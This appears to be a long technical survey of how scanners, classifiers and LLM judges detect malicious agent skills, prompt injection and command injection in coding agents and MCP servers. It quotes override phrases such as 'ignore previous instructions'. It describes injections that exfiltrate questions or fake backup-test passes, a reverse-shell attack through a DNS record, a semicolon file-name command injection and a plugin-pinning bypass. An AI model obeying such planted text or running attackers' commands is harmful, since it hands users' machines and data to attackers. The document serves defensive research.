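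These results probably overstate how well the scanners perform, because the researchers removed skills whose intent was unclear and skills that were risky without being malicious. Much of what SkillScan flags as vulnerable falls into these two categories, as does much of what reviewers handle daily. Newer judges were not always consistent either. Across three runs on one collection of real-world skills, Cisco's scanner with Qwen3.6 changed its verdict on 16.3 per cent of the skills, and a scanner from Tencent did so on 64.3 per cent.

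Using a larger model does not by itself prevent these errors. Truong-Le and colleagues tested a system led by Qwen3.5 122B, a model about 15 times the size of Qwen3:8B, on 140 skills. When given only the skills' contents, the system missed 26 of the 80 malicious skills and flagged 21 of the 60 harmless ones. When they added records of what each skill did in a sandbox, it missed 17 malicious skills and flagged 5 harmless ones. Adding the static findings as well reduced the misses to 12, and it still flagged 5 harmless skills. In this test, the evidence given to the system affected the results more than the difference in model size between the two systems did, though the systems also differed in other ways.

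Results also vary considerably between sets of skills. In *MalSkillBench* (2026), Cisco's scanner with a language model caught 92.7 per cent of malicious skills and flagged 1,465 of 4,000 harmless ones, or 37 per cent, about twice the rate that Yang's team measured. *MaliciousSkillBench* (2026), a separate benchmark, tested a trained detector on skills from sources not used in its training. It caught 95.6 per cent of the malicious skills but also flagged 62.4 per cent of the harmless ones. No detector in that study combined high recall with few false alarms across new sources.

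*SkillVetBench* (2026) reports that one LLM judge caught all 78 malicious skills in a test and flagged none of the 22 harmless ones. The study also makes clear that, with only 22 harmless skills, the data are compatible with a false positive rate of up to about 15 per cent. At that rate, if 1 per cent of skills were malicious, about 6 per cent of the judge's alerts would be for malicious skills.

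## Prompt injection: telling an attack from text that mentions one

A skill that defends against prompt injection usually has to quote some attacks, and a keyword rule will then flag it. *Anti-Injection-Skill*, a scan page on the skill registry ClawHub, covers a skill that checks everything an agent reads for hostile instructions. ClawHub's own scanner, ClawScan, matched three phrases in the skill, which the page lists as "ignore-previous-instructions", "you-are-now" and "system-prompt-override". ClawHub therefore requires a human review before anyone treats the skill as clean, even though the language model that read it classified it as benign and all 66 security vendors that checked it through VirusTotal called it clean.

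ClawHub's *Agent Hardening* (2026) covers a skill that tests whether an agent resists attacks. One test contains a hidden comment with the words "ignore previous instructions". ClawHub correctly identifies the comment as sample data and rates the finding low severity, but still gives the skill a verdict of "Review".

SkillScan's judge could overrule a keyword match if its confidence was high enough. On ClawHub, the match stands whatever the model concludes. Reviewers therefore have to spend time on every legitimate defensive skill, but exempting these skills would be risky because a malicious skill can pose as one. *Why Your “Skill Scanner” Is Just False Security (and Maybe Malware)* (2026), published by Snyk, which sells a competing scanner, describes a ClawHub skill called SkillGuard. It was presented as a tool for scanning other skills for threats, but it tried to install malicious software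 under the pretext of updating its definitions. ClawHub has since removed it.

Even a specialist who sees only the matched phrase can briefly mistake a warning for an attack. Aguirre (2026), in *AI Agent Skills*, describes a scan of 150 ClawHub skills and 88 skill repositories by Safety, a company that looks for malicious open-source packages. Its detector flagged 67 of the 238, and Safety confirmed none as malicious. One alert concerned agentmail, a skill for managing an agent's e-mail, which contained the phrase "Ignore previous instructions". Aguirre thought at first that this was a real attack, but the full passage was a security advisory. It warned that anyone could e-mail such an instruction to the agent and explained how to guard against it.

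### Letters inside a word

The agentmail rule found the phrase it was looking for, but *The Substring Trap*, an undated web page with a working demonstration, documents a scanner that often matched parts of unrelated words instead. The scanner searched 207,391 posts from social networks whose users are AI agents, using 56 keywords. One was DAN, the name of a well-known jailbreak. The scanner ignored case and matched those three letters even inside other words, such as "redundant", "dance" and "dangerous". This keyword produced 7,706 hits, none of them an attack.

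The scanner's author had published the result in good faith: 9.87 per cent of posts matched. Requiring whole words, and capitals for some keywords, cut the figure to 1.48 per cent with the same keywords and the same posts. (The page's numbers do not quite tally. The two percentages imply about 17,400 false matches, but the page lists 10,176.)

A better rule fixes this error completely, without anyone having to judge what a post means. The error is harder to notice than to fix, because 9.87 per cent was a plausible figure and the program ran normally. Reading a few dozen matches would have exposed it.

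The corrected figure still includes posts that only quote an attack, so *The Substring Trap* treats it as an upper bound on the true rate. Its lower bound, 0.083 per cent, is based on the phrases that most strongly suggest an attack. The true rate could still be above the upper bound, because the keywords miss injections worded differently, or below the lower bound, because people can quote those phrases too.

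Whole phrases can also match by coincidence. In *Who Is Prompt-Injecting Coding Agents?*, Nakibly and Babo (2026) searched a month of text on GitHub for 3,721 phrases. After they excluded the output of AI review tools and text by repository owners, 123 candidates remained, of which 116 were false positives. Fifty-three of these were ordinary English, such as "return exactly" or "new instructions". Longer phrases would avoid many of those matches but miss more attacks. Another 29 were vulnerability reports or security discussions that quoted attacks, and 12 were tests of detectors and input filters.

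### A phrase that someone only quotes

Philosophers of language distinguish using an expression from mentioning it. *Adversarial Pragmatics for AI Safety Evaluation* (2026) applies this distinction to language models with pairs of test prompts. In one prompt, the user asks for a summary of a web page that contains an instruction to output the word BLUE. In the other, the user gives that instruction directly. The words are almost the same, but only the direct instruction should make the model output BLUE.

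Rules can use some signs that a phrase is being quoted. Khodayari, Acharya and colleagues (2026), in *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild*, looked for planted instructions on web pages. For each match, they recorded the surrounding 1,000 characters and the part of the page that contained it, which helped them recognise tutorials, documentation and code examples. A skill scanner could similarly give less weight to a phrase in quotation marks or in a test file.

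But an attacker can also put a hostile instruction in quotation marks or label it as an example. Nakibly and Babo faced this problem with supposed security tests. They excluded a text from their count of attacks only if it was harmless and its content showed that it was a test, for instance by pointing the agent to an address that cannot receive data. If a text merely claimed to be a test while asking the agent to run commands, they counted it as an attack, because any attacker can make that claim.

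A quoted attack can still affect the model that reads it. ClawHub notes that a poorly isolated agent could mistake the sample in Agent Hardening for an instruction. The fact that a phrase is a quotation is therefore strong evidence of the author's purpose, but it doesn't guarantee that the text is harmless when an agent reads it.

### A real instruction with a legitimate purpose

Anti-Injection-Skill also contains a real instruction that overrides the agent's normal work. It tells the agent, in capitals, to run the skill before any other logic, on every user input and every tool output. A malicious skill could contain the same sentence, which makes this case harder to judge. ClawHub rates the instruction as low severity because a gatekeeper has to run first, but warns that the skill may block legitimate requests. The page's most serious finding, which doesn't concern attack phrases, is that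 the skill may send the text it checks to an outside model provider in one optional mode.

Aguirre found similar language, "overrides all other behaviours", in the protocol of a skill called tasksync, which is meant to keep an automated loop running. Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, opens an article about web injections by telling AI agents to treat the page as educational and not to follow the commands quoted in it. A pattern for text that gives orders to AI systems would match this protective notice as readily as an attack.

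Such instructions are common. Nakibly and Babo gave up on keywords for their main study and looked for text that GitHub hides from human readers but passes to agents. They searched issues (reports and requests), pull requests (proposed changes to code) and comments, and confirmed 2,281 items with hidden text addressed to an AI:

| Purpose of the hidden text | Items |
|---|---|
| A project coordinates its own agents | 1,519 |
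| Someone steers what an AI writes, for example by asking for reviews in Japanese | 374 |
| A project restricts agents or asks them to identify themselves | 345 |
| Someone attacks another party's agent | 43 |

Text counts as a prompt injection attack when it tries to make another party's agent act against that party. A project that tells its own agent to skip an issue is configuring it, while an outsider who tells the same agent to skip a security check is attacking the project. The wording may be identical, so a reviewer has to know who wrote the text, whose agent will read it and whom it would harm.

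Some of this can still be automated, because a rule can establish where text came from, though not whose interests it serves. Many projects put hidden guidance into the forms that contributors fill in, and GitHub copies it into every new item, where it looks like the contributor's own work. Nakibly and Babo compared the hidden text with each project's past and present forms. Of the 13,141 items that their language models had kept, 7,890 contained only text from such forms. For the remaining items, reviewers looked at the author's role in the project and searched its code for anything that reads the hidden text.

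### Trained classifiers and LLM judges

A keyword rule matches phrases that somebody chose, while a trained classifier learns from texts labelled as attacks or harmless. Training adjusts the classifier's weights until its scores separate the two groups. The classifier then scores new text and flags anything above a threshold. It can catch wordings that nobody listed, but it may learn to rely on features of its examples that don't indicate an attack.

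In *The Mirror Design Pattern*, Corll (2026) found that classifiers trained on loosely assembled data relied on fragments of words such as "secret" and "password", so they were detecting talk about sensitive subjects. Corll matched attacks with harmless texts of similar language, format, length and topic. A simple classifier trained on 5,000 such texts caught 96 per cent of the attacks in a test of 524 cases, while the smaller version of Prompt Guard 2, Meta's detector, caught 44 per cent. Corll still lists text that quotes or discusses attacks as an unsolved problem for this classifier, and leaves it to later stages of the pipeline.

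An LLM judge works from a question in ordinary language and can consider context, such as what a skill is for. When Safety added an AI review of flagged results, its false positive rate fell below 5 per cent. Aguirre does not define the rate, but since Safety confirmed none of the skills as malicious, the figure presumably means fewer than 12 false alarms among the 238. The text a judge examines may also contain instructions to the judge, a kind of attack that does not work on a simple classifier. To guard against this, Nakibly and Babo put the suspicious text between special markers, deleted any forged copies of those markers and told the model never to follow instructions between them.

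Their judge was nonetheless often wrong about which texts were attacks. Of the items left after the check against project forms, it had labelled 1,019 as attacks. Reviewers confirmed only 32 of these. Another 101 were projects' messages to their own agents, whose commanding tone resembles that of an attack. The judge had also put 11 of the 43 real attacks in the milder category of steering what an AI writes. It had only the hidden text, the title and a few facts about the item, while the reviewers could read the whole item, the project's code and the author's history. With the same evidence, it might have done much better.

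*From Detection to Decision* (2026) compared an LLM judge with Prompt Guard and another detector. The judge was best at ranking attacks above harmless texts. But when thresholds were set so that each method flagged only 1 per cent of harmless texts, they caught between 0.9 and 12.5 per cent of attacks. The mixture of tests was deliberately difficult, so these are not rates to expect in normal use. The results suggest that such scores are safer for deciding what a person reads first than for blocking text automatically.

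### Benchmarks of over-defence

Researchers call it over-defence when a detector flags harmless text because of its trigger words. NotInject, an early benchmark by Li and colleagues, consists of 339 harmless prompts, each with one, two or three words typical of injections, so every alert on it is a false alarm.

Several recent detectors do well on NotInject. In *Safety Reconstructed* (2026), the new detector LLaDA-Guard and the older ShieldGemma raised no false alarms. Granite flagged 1.8 per cent of prompts with one trigger word and 10.6 per cent of those with three, while Qwen3Guard flagged none of the first group and 3.5 per cent of the second. We would expect this pattern if a detector partly adds up suspicious words. Extra rules can also raise false alarms. In *Beyond Pattern Matching* (2026), adding one detector to a scanner increased its false alarms on NotInject from 3 to 13.

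However, a good score on NotInject may not mean much. Its creators cautioned that it might underestimate over-defence on realistic prompts, and *PIDS-Bench* (Shire and Kim, 2026) gives strong reasons to think it does. Shire and Kim assembled 1,472 harmless prompts about security, system prompts and similar subjects, 872 from public collections and 600 written to resemble attacks. A second annotator, who could not see the original labels, agreed with them on whether a prompt was harmless in 199 of 200 sampled cases.

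The table also gives each detector's F1 on a more ordinary test set. F1 combines precision P and recall R into one number, 2PR / (P + R), which is 1 for a perfect detector.

| Detector | F1 on the ordinary test | Harmless security-related prompts flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Keywords and patterns | 0.07 | 22.9% |
| Word-frequency classifier | 0.97 | 40.9% |
| DistilBERT, trained for the study | 0.98 | 47.0% |
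| DeBERTa-v3, trained for the study | 0.99 | 38.3% |
| ProtectAI's detector | 0.90 | 21.6% |
| DeBERTa-PI | 0.80 | 80.4% |
| Prompt Guard 2 | 0.54 | 15.2% |
| Llama Guard 3-1B | 0.57 | 18.0% |

The word-frequency classifier, DistilBERT and DeBERTa-v3 had an advantage on the ordinary test because their training data came from the same collection as the test. The other trained detectors ran with their default settings, so small differences between rows mean little. The keyword rules caught only 3.5 per cent of the attacks in the ordinary test and flagged no harmless text there, but they flagged almost a quarter of the harmless prompts about security. On a site where people discuss security, such rules would mostly flag harmless discussion.

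DeBERTa-v3 was the best detector on the ordinary test, but it flagged 31 per cent of the harmless prompts from public collections. Changing the threshold would not help much, because most of the false alarms had high scores. In one training run, 63 per cent of the harmless prompts scored 0.1 or less and 32 per cent scored 0.9 or more. Shire and Kim then added harmless lookalikes to the training data. This removed nearly all the false alarms on the prompts written for the study, but many remained on the public prompts. They did not test whether lookalikes drawn from the public collections would have worked better.

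Over-defence can also occur without security vocabulary. *Passing the Test You Trained On* (2026) tested detectors on the output of an agent's tools, such as confirmation of a password change. ProtectAI's detector flagged 0.5 per cent of ordinary web pages and 1.2 per cent of e-mails, but 30 and 67 per cent of harmless tool output from two agent benchmarks. In the first benchmark, the false alarms would have stopped 69 per cent of the agent's tasks. Some other detectors flagged almost nothing, so the problem is avoidable, but a low false-alarm rate on web pages does not predict a low rate on tool output.

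### Attacks without attack phrases

Keyword matching more easily makes the opposite error, missing a real injection, because the same instruction can be worded in many ways. Mecca and colleagues ran Cisco's scanner without a language model on 165 skills with known injections. It flagged only one, which contained the literal words "IGNORE PREVIOUS INSTRUCTIONS". *Beyond Pattern Matching* tested a wider range of detectors on 30 paraphrased injections in business documents. The detectors caught every injection in three of the five groups, but only half of the attempts to override instructions and a sixth of the attempts to obtain the system prompt.

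A list of English phrases also can't catch injections written in other languages. One of Mecca's test cases is a Chinese-language skill for travellers with medical needs. Its injection, also in Chinese, tells the agent to send every question the user asks to an outside server and presents this as an audit requirement.

Ordinary-sounding requests are harder still, because their wording may not seem odd in any language. Another of Mecca's injections asks the agent to correct any failed result in a backup test to a pass, to avoid needless alarm. It contains no command or outside address, but it defeats the purpose of the skill, which is to check whether backups work. Nakibly and Babo found a real case on GitHub, in a project whose coding agent builds features that users request. One user asked for a new game command and, in hidden text, asked the agent to secretly award them a million points.

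A scanner can miss an attack and also flag harmless text. Snyk built a test skill that posed as a deployment tool and sent the name of the user's computer to a remote server. Skill Defender, a scanner from ClawHub, rated the skill clean. It then rated itself dangerous, with 20 findings, because its reference files contain the patterns it searches for. This was a single test by a competitor, so it is weak evidence of how often Skill Defender fails, but the false alarm has the same cause as the alerts on ClawHub's defensive skills.

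Trained detectors can classify such attacks as safe with high confidence. In *Confidently Wrong*, Biswas (2026) tested three detectors on several kinds of attack, including instructions that change a model's behaviour without any harmful wording, such as an order to translate its answer. For the attacks they missed, the detectors' average estimated probability of attack was 1 per cent or less. An LLM judge also tended to miss the harmless-sounding instructions. A very low score is therefore weak evidence that a text is safe.

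Sometimes the scanner never receives the text containing the instruction, which may be in an image, in a document that the agent opens later or on a web page that the skill refers to. Biswas gave the detectors at most 512 tokens of each document and placed the planted instructions at the end, so the detectors would not have received the instruction in a longer document. Text can also be hidden in invisible characters. Nakibly and Babo decoded 1,797 such passages by hand in project description files and found one addressed to an agent reading the file, which their classifier could not have detected. A pipeline should record material like this as unexamined.

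### Matching a finding to a known injection

A scanner can flag a skill because of an unrelated passage and miss the injection the skill contains. Mecca and colleagues designed SkillSecurer's tests to catch this mistake.

For one set of tests, a language model alters a harmless skill and records exactly what it added. The scanner receives only the altered skill and must support each finding with a quotation, and SkillSecurer discards any quotation that does not occur in the skill. A separate program, the verifier, then compares each remaining quotation with the recorded injection. It ignores capitals, extra spaces and formatting, and calculates a similarity from 0 to 1:

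Similarity = 2M / (length of injection + length of quotation)

The similarity score is 2M/T, where M is the number of matching characters and T is the combined length of the quotation and the recorded injection. At 0.8 or above, the verifier accepts that the scanner found the injection. Below that, another language model decides, with access to the recorded injection and the differences between the original and altered files. This second check is needed because a correct quotation can score below 0.8. For example, a finding that accurately quotes 60 characters of a 100-character injection scores 120/160, or 0.75.

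To compare findings from different scanners, Mecca and colleagues use four labels for where the evidence comes from:

| Label | What the evidence shows | Counts as finding the injection |
|---|---|---|
| Injected | It overlaps the recorded text or clearly describes what that text does | Yes |
| Pre-existing | It was already in the original skill | No |
| Configuration | It concerns metadata, permissions, packaging or referenced files | No |
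| Ambiguous | It is too vague to tell | No |

If someone planted an injection in document-screener, a finding about a warning phrase the skill already contained would count as "pre-existing". Such a finding can still be correct, because the original skill may have a real weakness.

The results change considerably depending on whether a scanner only has to flag a skill or must also identify the injection in it. Of the 165 skills, NVIDIA's SkillSpector, run without a language model, flagged 80 per cent but identified the injection in only 30 to 32 per cent. Cisco's scanner, using Claude Sonnet 5, flagged every skill and identified the injection in about 79 per cent. SkillSecurer, using the same model, identified the injection in every skill. The identification rates for the competing scanners are less certain because a language model judged whether each finding matched the injection, and human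 reviewers agreed with it in 52 of 64 sampled cases.

This method needs a known injection, and a registry does not have one when a stranger uploads a skill. The quotation is still useful there because it shows a reviewer where to look. In a sample of findings from popular skills, three reviewers examined 26 that SkillSecurer had classed as agent goal hijack and confirmed 21 by majority vote. They considered the confirmed findings exploitable weaknesses, not deliberate injections. Most of the findings they rejected, across all categories, assumed that an attacker controlled something when nothing in the skill suggested it.

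### From phrase match to planted instruction

Matches found in searches of public websites need a lot of checking before they can be confirmed as prompt injection. *AI threats in the wild* (April 2026) describes how Google searched Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, for phrases typical of prompt injection, had its Gemini model classify the matches and then had people review the results. Most of the initial matches were harmless, and many of them came from research papers and articles about prompt injection. Google doesn't give counts for each stage, but Khodayari and colleagues do for their search of about half of the archive's October 2025 edition. The table shows their figures beside those from GitHub.

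| Stage | Public web, Khodayari and colleagues | GitHub, Nakibly and Babo |
|---|---|---|
| Material searched | 1.2 billion web addresses | 142.7 million issues, pull requests and comments |
| First filter | 27,860 phrase matches | 4,902,477 items with hidden text |
| Kept by language models | Stage not used | 13,141 |
| Left after removing text from project forms | Stage not used | 5,251 |
| Confirmed as addressed to an AI | 12,075 | 2,281 |
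| Attacks on another party's agent | No separate count | 43 |

On the web, 43 per cent of the phrase matches were planted instructions, compared with about 6 per cent (7 of 123) in the keyword test on GitHub. Part of the difference comes from the rules of each study. Khodayari's team counted every match in an HTTP header as a planted instruction. Headers are technical information that a server sends before a page and that browsers do not display. Without the 5,408 header cases, the share falls to about 30 per cent. The GitHub test also excluded text by repository owners, whereas four fifths of the confirmed web cases came from site operators.

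"Confirmed" here means that the text is an instruction to an AI system, whether or not it is harmful. Khodayari and colleagues also searched two other sources, which brought their total to 15,387 instructions. More than half were requests for random or otherwise useless output, apparently meant to spoil the results of automated data collection. Thousands were requests not to reuse personal or copyrighted material, or attempts to make AI systems reveal themselves. Only 13 were attempts to obtain confidential data.

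Attacks on GitHub were so rare that a detector that wrongly flagged one harmless item in a thousand would have sent reviewers about 143,000 false alarms and at most 43 attacks.

Few of the planted instructions work on current models. In Khodayari's trials with 13 models, compliance was highest, at 8 per cent, among smaller models that received pages as plain text. Nakibly and Babo replayed the 43 GitHub attacks against five models. One small, fast model carried out 19 per cent of them, but none succeeded once the hidden comments were removed. Removing hidden comments would also disable the messages that projects use to coordinate their own agents.

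## Unsafe command execution: when a coding agent runs an attacker's code

An attacker can run a command on someone's machine without hiding any text. Hall and Engelbrecht (2026) showed this in *Clone This Repo and I Own Your Machine*, using Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, and a public repository in which every file looked ordinary. The user asked Claude Code to get the freshly copied project running, and the attacker gained a live shell on the user's machine. They published the demonstration in June 2026 for 0DIN, Mozilla's programme that rewards people for reporting flaws in AI systems.

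### How the 0DIN demonstration worked

The repository's setup instructions were to install some packages and then run an initialisation command. Claude Code installed the packages and tried to use the program, which stopped with an error naming the same command. Claude Code then ran the command, as most developers would.

The command started a shell script that looked up a text record in the Domain Name System (DNS), the internet's directory of names and addresses. The attacker controlled this record, and the script ran its text as a command. That opened a reverse shell, a connection from the user's machine to the attacker's that let the attacker run commands with all the user's permissions. The user's terminal displayed only two lines, one announcing the setup and one reporting that the environment was ready.

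| Step | Evidence | What could have captured it |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code reads the setup notes | Ordinary installation instructions | A text scan, though it would find nothing odd |
| The program stops with an error | The error message and the code behind it | The agent's transcript; a code scan |
| Claude Code runs the initialisation command | The command and the error that prompted it | The agent's transcript; a process log |
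| The script looks up the DNS record | The lookup in the script; the query and its answer | A code scan; a DNS log |
| The script runs the answer | Code that passes fetched text to a shell; a new process | A data-flow scan, but without the text; a process log, with the text |
| The new shell contacts the attacker | An outgoing connection that belongs to a shell | A connection log on the machine; a firewall log, in less detail |

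Hall and Engelbrecht argue that nobody looks at these pieces together. Static analysis (examining code without running it) finds a DNS lookup, network monitoring records a name being resolved, and the agent encounters a setup step that it already has permission to run. This is a fair account of the first four rows, but the last two are more suspicious because a setup script has little reason to start an interactive shell connected to an unknown address. The attacker had encoded the command, so a filter that searches network traffic for known attack strings would miss it. A process log that keeps each program's arguments would still contain the encoded text, which an investigator could decode.

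The demonstration shows that the sequence can work, but Hall and Engelbrecht give no success rate, and 0DIN sells a security scanner. SecurityWeek describes the same sequence but relies on their account.

They call the attack an indirect prompt injection, but that label is debatable because the notes and the error message asked only for a normal setup. A developer following them by hand would have lost control of the machine in the same way. Using an agent removed the chance that a cautious person would read the script before running it. "Unsafe command execution" is a more defensible label, since an attacker's command undoubtedly ran.

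### From a dangerous call to a traced path

The simplest way to find command execution in code is to search for functions that start other programs, as SkillScan's code patterns do. A slightly better rule looks for commands that the code assembles from parts, but neither method shows who controls those parts.

Suppose that document-screener, the imaginary skill that checks strangers' documents, also counts the words in a file. In the Python language, it could count the words in its own manual like this:

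`subprocess.run("wc -w manual.txt", shell=True)`

The command is fixed, so nobody outside can change it. To count the words in a stranger's document, the script might use the same call with the document's name added:

`subprocess.run("wc -w " + name, shell=True)`

If the name is `letter.txt`, this works as intended. But the shell treats a semicolon as the end of one command and the start of the next, and Linux and macOS both allow semicolons in file names. If the stranger names the document `letter.txt; date`, the shell tries to count the words in `letter.txt`, which may not exist, and then runs the stranger's command on the user's machine, which harmlessly prints today's date.

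A search for dangerous functions flags both lines, while a search for assembled commands flags only the second. But it would flag the second line even if `name` always came from a fixed list inside the script. A scanner has to trace where `name` comes from to tell these cases apart.

Source-to-sink tracing, also called taint analysis, does this. The people who set it up list the sources (places where untrusted data enters), the sinks (functions where that data could do harm) and the sanitisers (steps that make the data safe). The tool then follows each value from its source through assignments and function calls, and raises an alert if the value can reach a sink without passing through a sanitiser. Here the source is the stranger's file name, the sink is the call that starts the shell, and nothing between them cleans the name.

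The usual repair is to stop using the shell:

`subprocess.run(["wc", "-w", "--", name])`

Python now hands the name to the word-counting program as a separate item, and the semicolon is just an odd character in a file name. (The two hyphens prevent a name that begins with a hyphen from being read as an option.) This is the same principle as a parameterised database query. Sun, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *VIPER-MCP*, consider it the strongest of three common defences, ahead of lists of permitted values and checks that a file path stays inside an allowed folder. The repair stops the stranger from adding a command, but a path check may still be needed to stop the script from opening a private file.

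Tracing could also detect Hall and Engelbrecht's attack, which they claim no scanner would ever catch. SkillScan's rule for downloads passed straight to a shell covers two download programs, `curl` and `wget`, so it would miss a DNS answer that the script first stores in a variable. A tracer that can read shell scripts and treats network answers as untrusted could follow the stored text to the shell and raise an alert. Hall and Engelbrecht are right, however, that a scanner could not report what the command was, because the command was never in the repository.

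The claim that the repository contained no malicious code is also generous, because a script that runs any text a stranger's server supplies is a back door, even when the text is harmless. But some legitimate installers do much the same thing, so the alert alone would not have shown whether the script was malicious.

### Why a shell call proves little

Coding agents are meant to run commands, so a shell call in an agent's tool is evidence that the agent can run them. A traced path from outside input to that call is evidence that the input could influence what runs. Neither establishes whether anyone authorised the resulting command.

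Many of an agent's tools come from Model Context Protocol (MCP) servers, programs that offer tools to agents through a common standard. Sun and colleagues don't count a tool as vulnerable if its stated purpose is to run arbitrary commands, because users who install it expect it to do that. The same behaviour in another tool can be a serious flaw. Bytebot, an agent that operates a desktop computer, had a tool for writing files. Nothing in the tool's description suggested that it ran shell commands, but it inserted the destination path into one and ran it with administrator rights. A specially written path could therefore give an attacker full control inside the program's container.

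*Agent Smith in Action* (Zha, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a less clear-cut case, in which an MCP server's terminal tool blocks certain dangerous commands. The list of blocked commands is good evidence of what the developer meant to forbid. But the server also has a tool that writes files, so an attacker can save a forbidden command in a script and then use the terminal to run the script. Tracing the code within each tool will not find this connection, because neither tool calls the other and the agent or user connects them by using one after the other.

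Zha and colleagues searched 100 servers for such chains and confirmed 19, on nine servers. When they ran only the last tool in each chain, with the same starting conditions and privileges, none of the 19 effects occurred. This is strong evidence that the combination of tools caused them.

Permissions also don't reliably show what a user has authorised. Red Hat (2026) notes that every component of a Claude Code plugin inherits the user's full permissions. A skill may call a command, which calls a script, which contacts an MCP server, even though the user agreed only to the installation. In the 0DIN case, the user arguably authorised the initialisation command but not the reverse shell, although both ran under the same account.

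### What scanners find in MCP servers

Zha and colleagues also measured how many scanner reports pass a practical test. They distinguish three levels of evidence. A candidate is a suspicious path that has passed some structural checks. It becomes a reported finding when a language model drafts a test and predicts a visible effect, such as a new file. It becomes a confirmed finding only when an analyst reproduces that effect in an isolated virtual machine.

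Researchers ran five scanners on the same 100 servers and applied the same test to the reports, which cover several kinds of flaw, including command execution.

| Scanner | Reports | Confirmed | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Semgrep, with fixed rules | 141 | 27 | 19.1% |
| Tencent's AI-Infra-Guard, based on a language model | 191 | 70 | 36.6% |
| Cisco's MCP scanner | 2 | 0 | 0% |
| A language model reading the raw code | 126 | 64 | 50.8% |
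| SCAN-MCP, the scanner built for the study | 150 | 124 | 82.7% |

Semgrep's false alarms were typically dangerous functions that no outside input could reach, or that the surrounding code kept within safe limits. AI-Infra-Guard often reported harmless behaviour as a flaw, such as an ordinary error message as a leak. Some of SCAN-MCP's 26 unconfirmed reports may still be correct, because confirming them required a login or a storage service that the analysts did not have.

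SCAN-MCP's high precision depends on evidence filters that also discard some real flaws. With the filters switched off, it produced 519 reports, of which the analysts confirmed 168. The filters removed 325 unconfirmed reports and 44 real flaws. AI-Infra-Guard found 43 confirmed flaws that SCAN-MCP had not reported, so a team with time for the extra checking would benefit from running both.

SCAN-MCP reported 27,123 findings on a full collection of 10,121 servers, and Zha and colleagues rightly don't describe them as confirmed. Multiplying that number by 82.7 per cent would be risky, because the sample yielded only 1.5 reports per server, compared with 2.7 in the full collection, and may differ in other ways too.

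Sun and colleagues automated the practical test. Their tool, VIPER-MCP, traces data from an agent's arguments to the functions that run commands, open files or fetch web addresses. A language model then writes requests that might lead an agent to use the suspect tool, while a monitor inside the server records whether the outside value reaches the dangerous function. Across 39,884 repositories, VIPER-MCP found 106 previously unknown flaws, each with an observed effect. They include command injections and flaws in how servers handle file paths and web addresses. In a timing test on 500 servers, the static stage took 83 seconds on average and the practical test took 813.

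Their comparison used 130 vulnerable servers and 130 that two experts had judged free of such flaws.

| Scanner | Vulnerable servers missed | Harmless servers flagged |
|---|---|---|
| MCPSafetyScanner, which probes running servers | 83 of 130 | 56 of 130 |
| Cisco's MCP scanner, judging tool descriptions | 95 of 130 | 32 of 130 |
| VIPER-MCP | 10 of 130 | 0 of 130 |

The comparison favours VIPER-MCP because it had already discovered 67 of the 130 vulnerable servers. If it found all of those again, it caught 53 of the other 63, or 84 per cent, compared with 92 per cent overall. That would still be far better than the other tools. Cisco's scanner did badly mainly because flaws like bytebot's are in the code and don't show in the description.

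A practical test that fails to trigger a flaw is weak evidence of safety. The agent calling one server kept changing a specially written file path into a normal one, so VIPER-MCP needed eight rounds of rewording to confirm a command injection. The choice of model matters even more. When Claude Haiku 4.5 wrote and scored the test requests, VIPER-MCP triggered flaws in at most 2 of the 130 vulnerable servers, because the model refused to help with the attack. With GPT-5.4-mini, it triggered flaws in 83 to 88. A pipeline that recorded the refusals as passes would have marked almost every vulnerable server as safe.

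Static tools have similar blind spots. *Auditing MCP Servers for Over-Privileged Tool Capabilities* (2026) tested a static analyser on nine deliberately vulnerable servers. The analyser flagged both Python servers but none of the seven JavaScript ones, because it could not parse JavaScript properly. Running the servers in a sandbox exposed all seven. After the static scan, those seven should have been marked "unknown".

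### Plugin4Shell: when the scanned code is not the installed code

A static scan's results apply only if the code that runs is the code that was scanned. In September 2026, AIR's *Plugin4Shell* reported that this condition could fail in four major coding agents: Claude Code, OpenAI's Codex, GitHub Copilot and Google's Gemini CLI. AIR is a security company that sells a vetted marketplace for agent plugins, and it says the flaw did not affect that marketplace.

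Plugin marketplaces try to prevent later tampering by pinning. A reviewer approves one snapshot of the plugin's code, and the marketplace records the snapshot's 40-character identifier, called a commit hash. The agent should then install only that snapshot. AIR found that the agents requested the right snapshot but never checked what they had received. Someone who controlled the plugin's repository could exploit the way Git, the program that manages the code, resolves names and make the request return different code. The agent would still report that it had successfully installed the approved version.

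A scan of the approved snapshot would be accurate but would not help the victim. A better rule or a more careful reviewer would not help either, because the scan and the review would both cover the wrong code.

The attacker needs control of the plugin's repository, which limits who could use the flaw. That condition is plausible, though, as AIR's earlier research reports 925 hijackings of skills already in use, each through the skill's repository.

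Constantin (2026) reports in the news article *Plugin4Shell* that the flaw of the same name can be fixed with one line of code. After fetching a plugin, the agent checks it against the approved hash and stops if they don't match. By 21 September, Anthropic and OpenAI had released fixes, but Microsoft had not. Google did not plan one because it was retiring Gemini CLI. AIR argues that marketplaces cannot solve the problem alone because the agent fetches the plugin on the user's machine. A marketplace could block one form of the attack by accepting plugins only from hosts that reject misleading names. However, this would exclude hosts that the agents officially support and would not protect Gemini CLI.

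A triage record should therefore contain the hash of the installed files, calculated on the machine where they run, and not only the hash that the agent requested.

0DIN's advice leaves the same gap between checking and running. Hall and Engelbrecht want agents to display everything a setup command will run, including whatever its scripts fetch. That would have helped their imaginary victim, but an attacker can still edit the DNS record between the display and the run. The agent would have to run the text it displayed, without fetching it again.

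### What runtime evidence can prove

Runtime evidence records what happened when a program ran. It avoids the problem of scanning the wrong code, but each kind of record supports only some conclusions.

| Evidence | About the cause | About authorisation | About harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Traced path in the code (static) | Outside input could shape a command | At most, what the developer declared | Harm is possible |
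| Process log | Which program started the command | Which account ran it | What the command was, but not always its effect |
| Network log | Which program connected, if recorded on the machine | Nothing by itself | Contact with an outside address, but often not what passed between them |
| File changes | What changed and when | Nothing by itself | Damage or tampering, but not copying |
| Agent's transcript | What the model read before it acted | The user's request and any approvals | Only what the tools reported back |

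In the 0DIN case, the process log would connect the reverse shell to the setup script and the script to Claude Code. The transcript would show the error message that came just before. It would take both records to explain the cause convincingly. The transcript would also contain the user's request, which nobody could read as permission for a stranger to take over the machine.

Harm is harder to establish. The outgoing connection proves that the attacker could type commands, but not that they copied the user's keys, and reading a key need not change any file. An investigator would probably have to assume the keys were compromised and replace them as a precaution, but should not record a confirmed theft.

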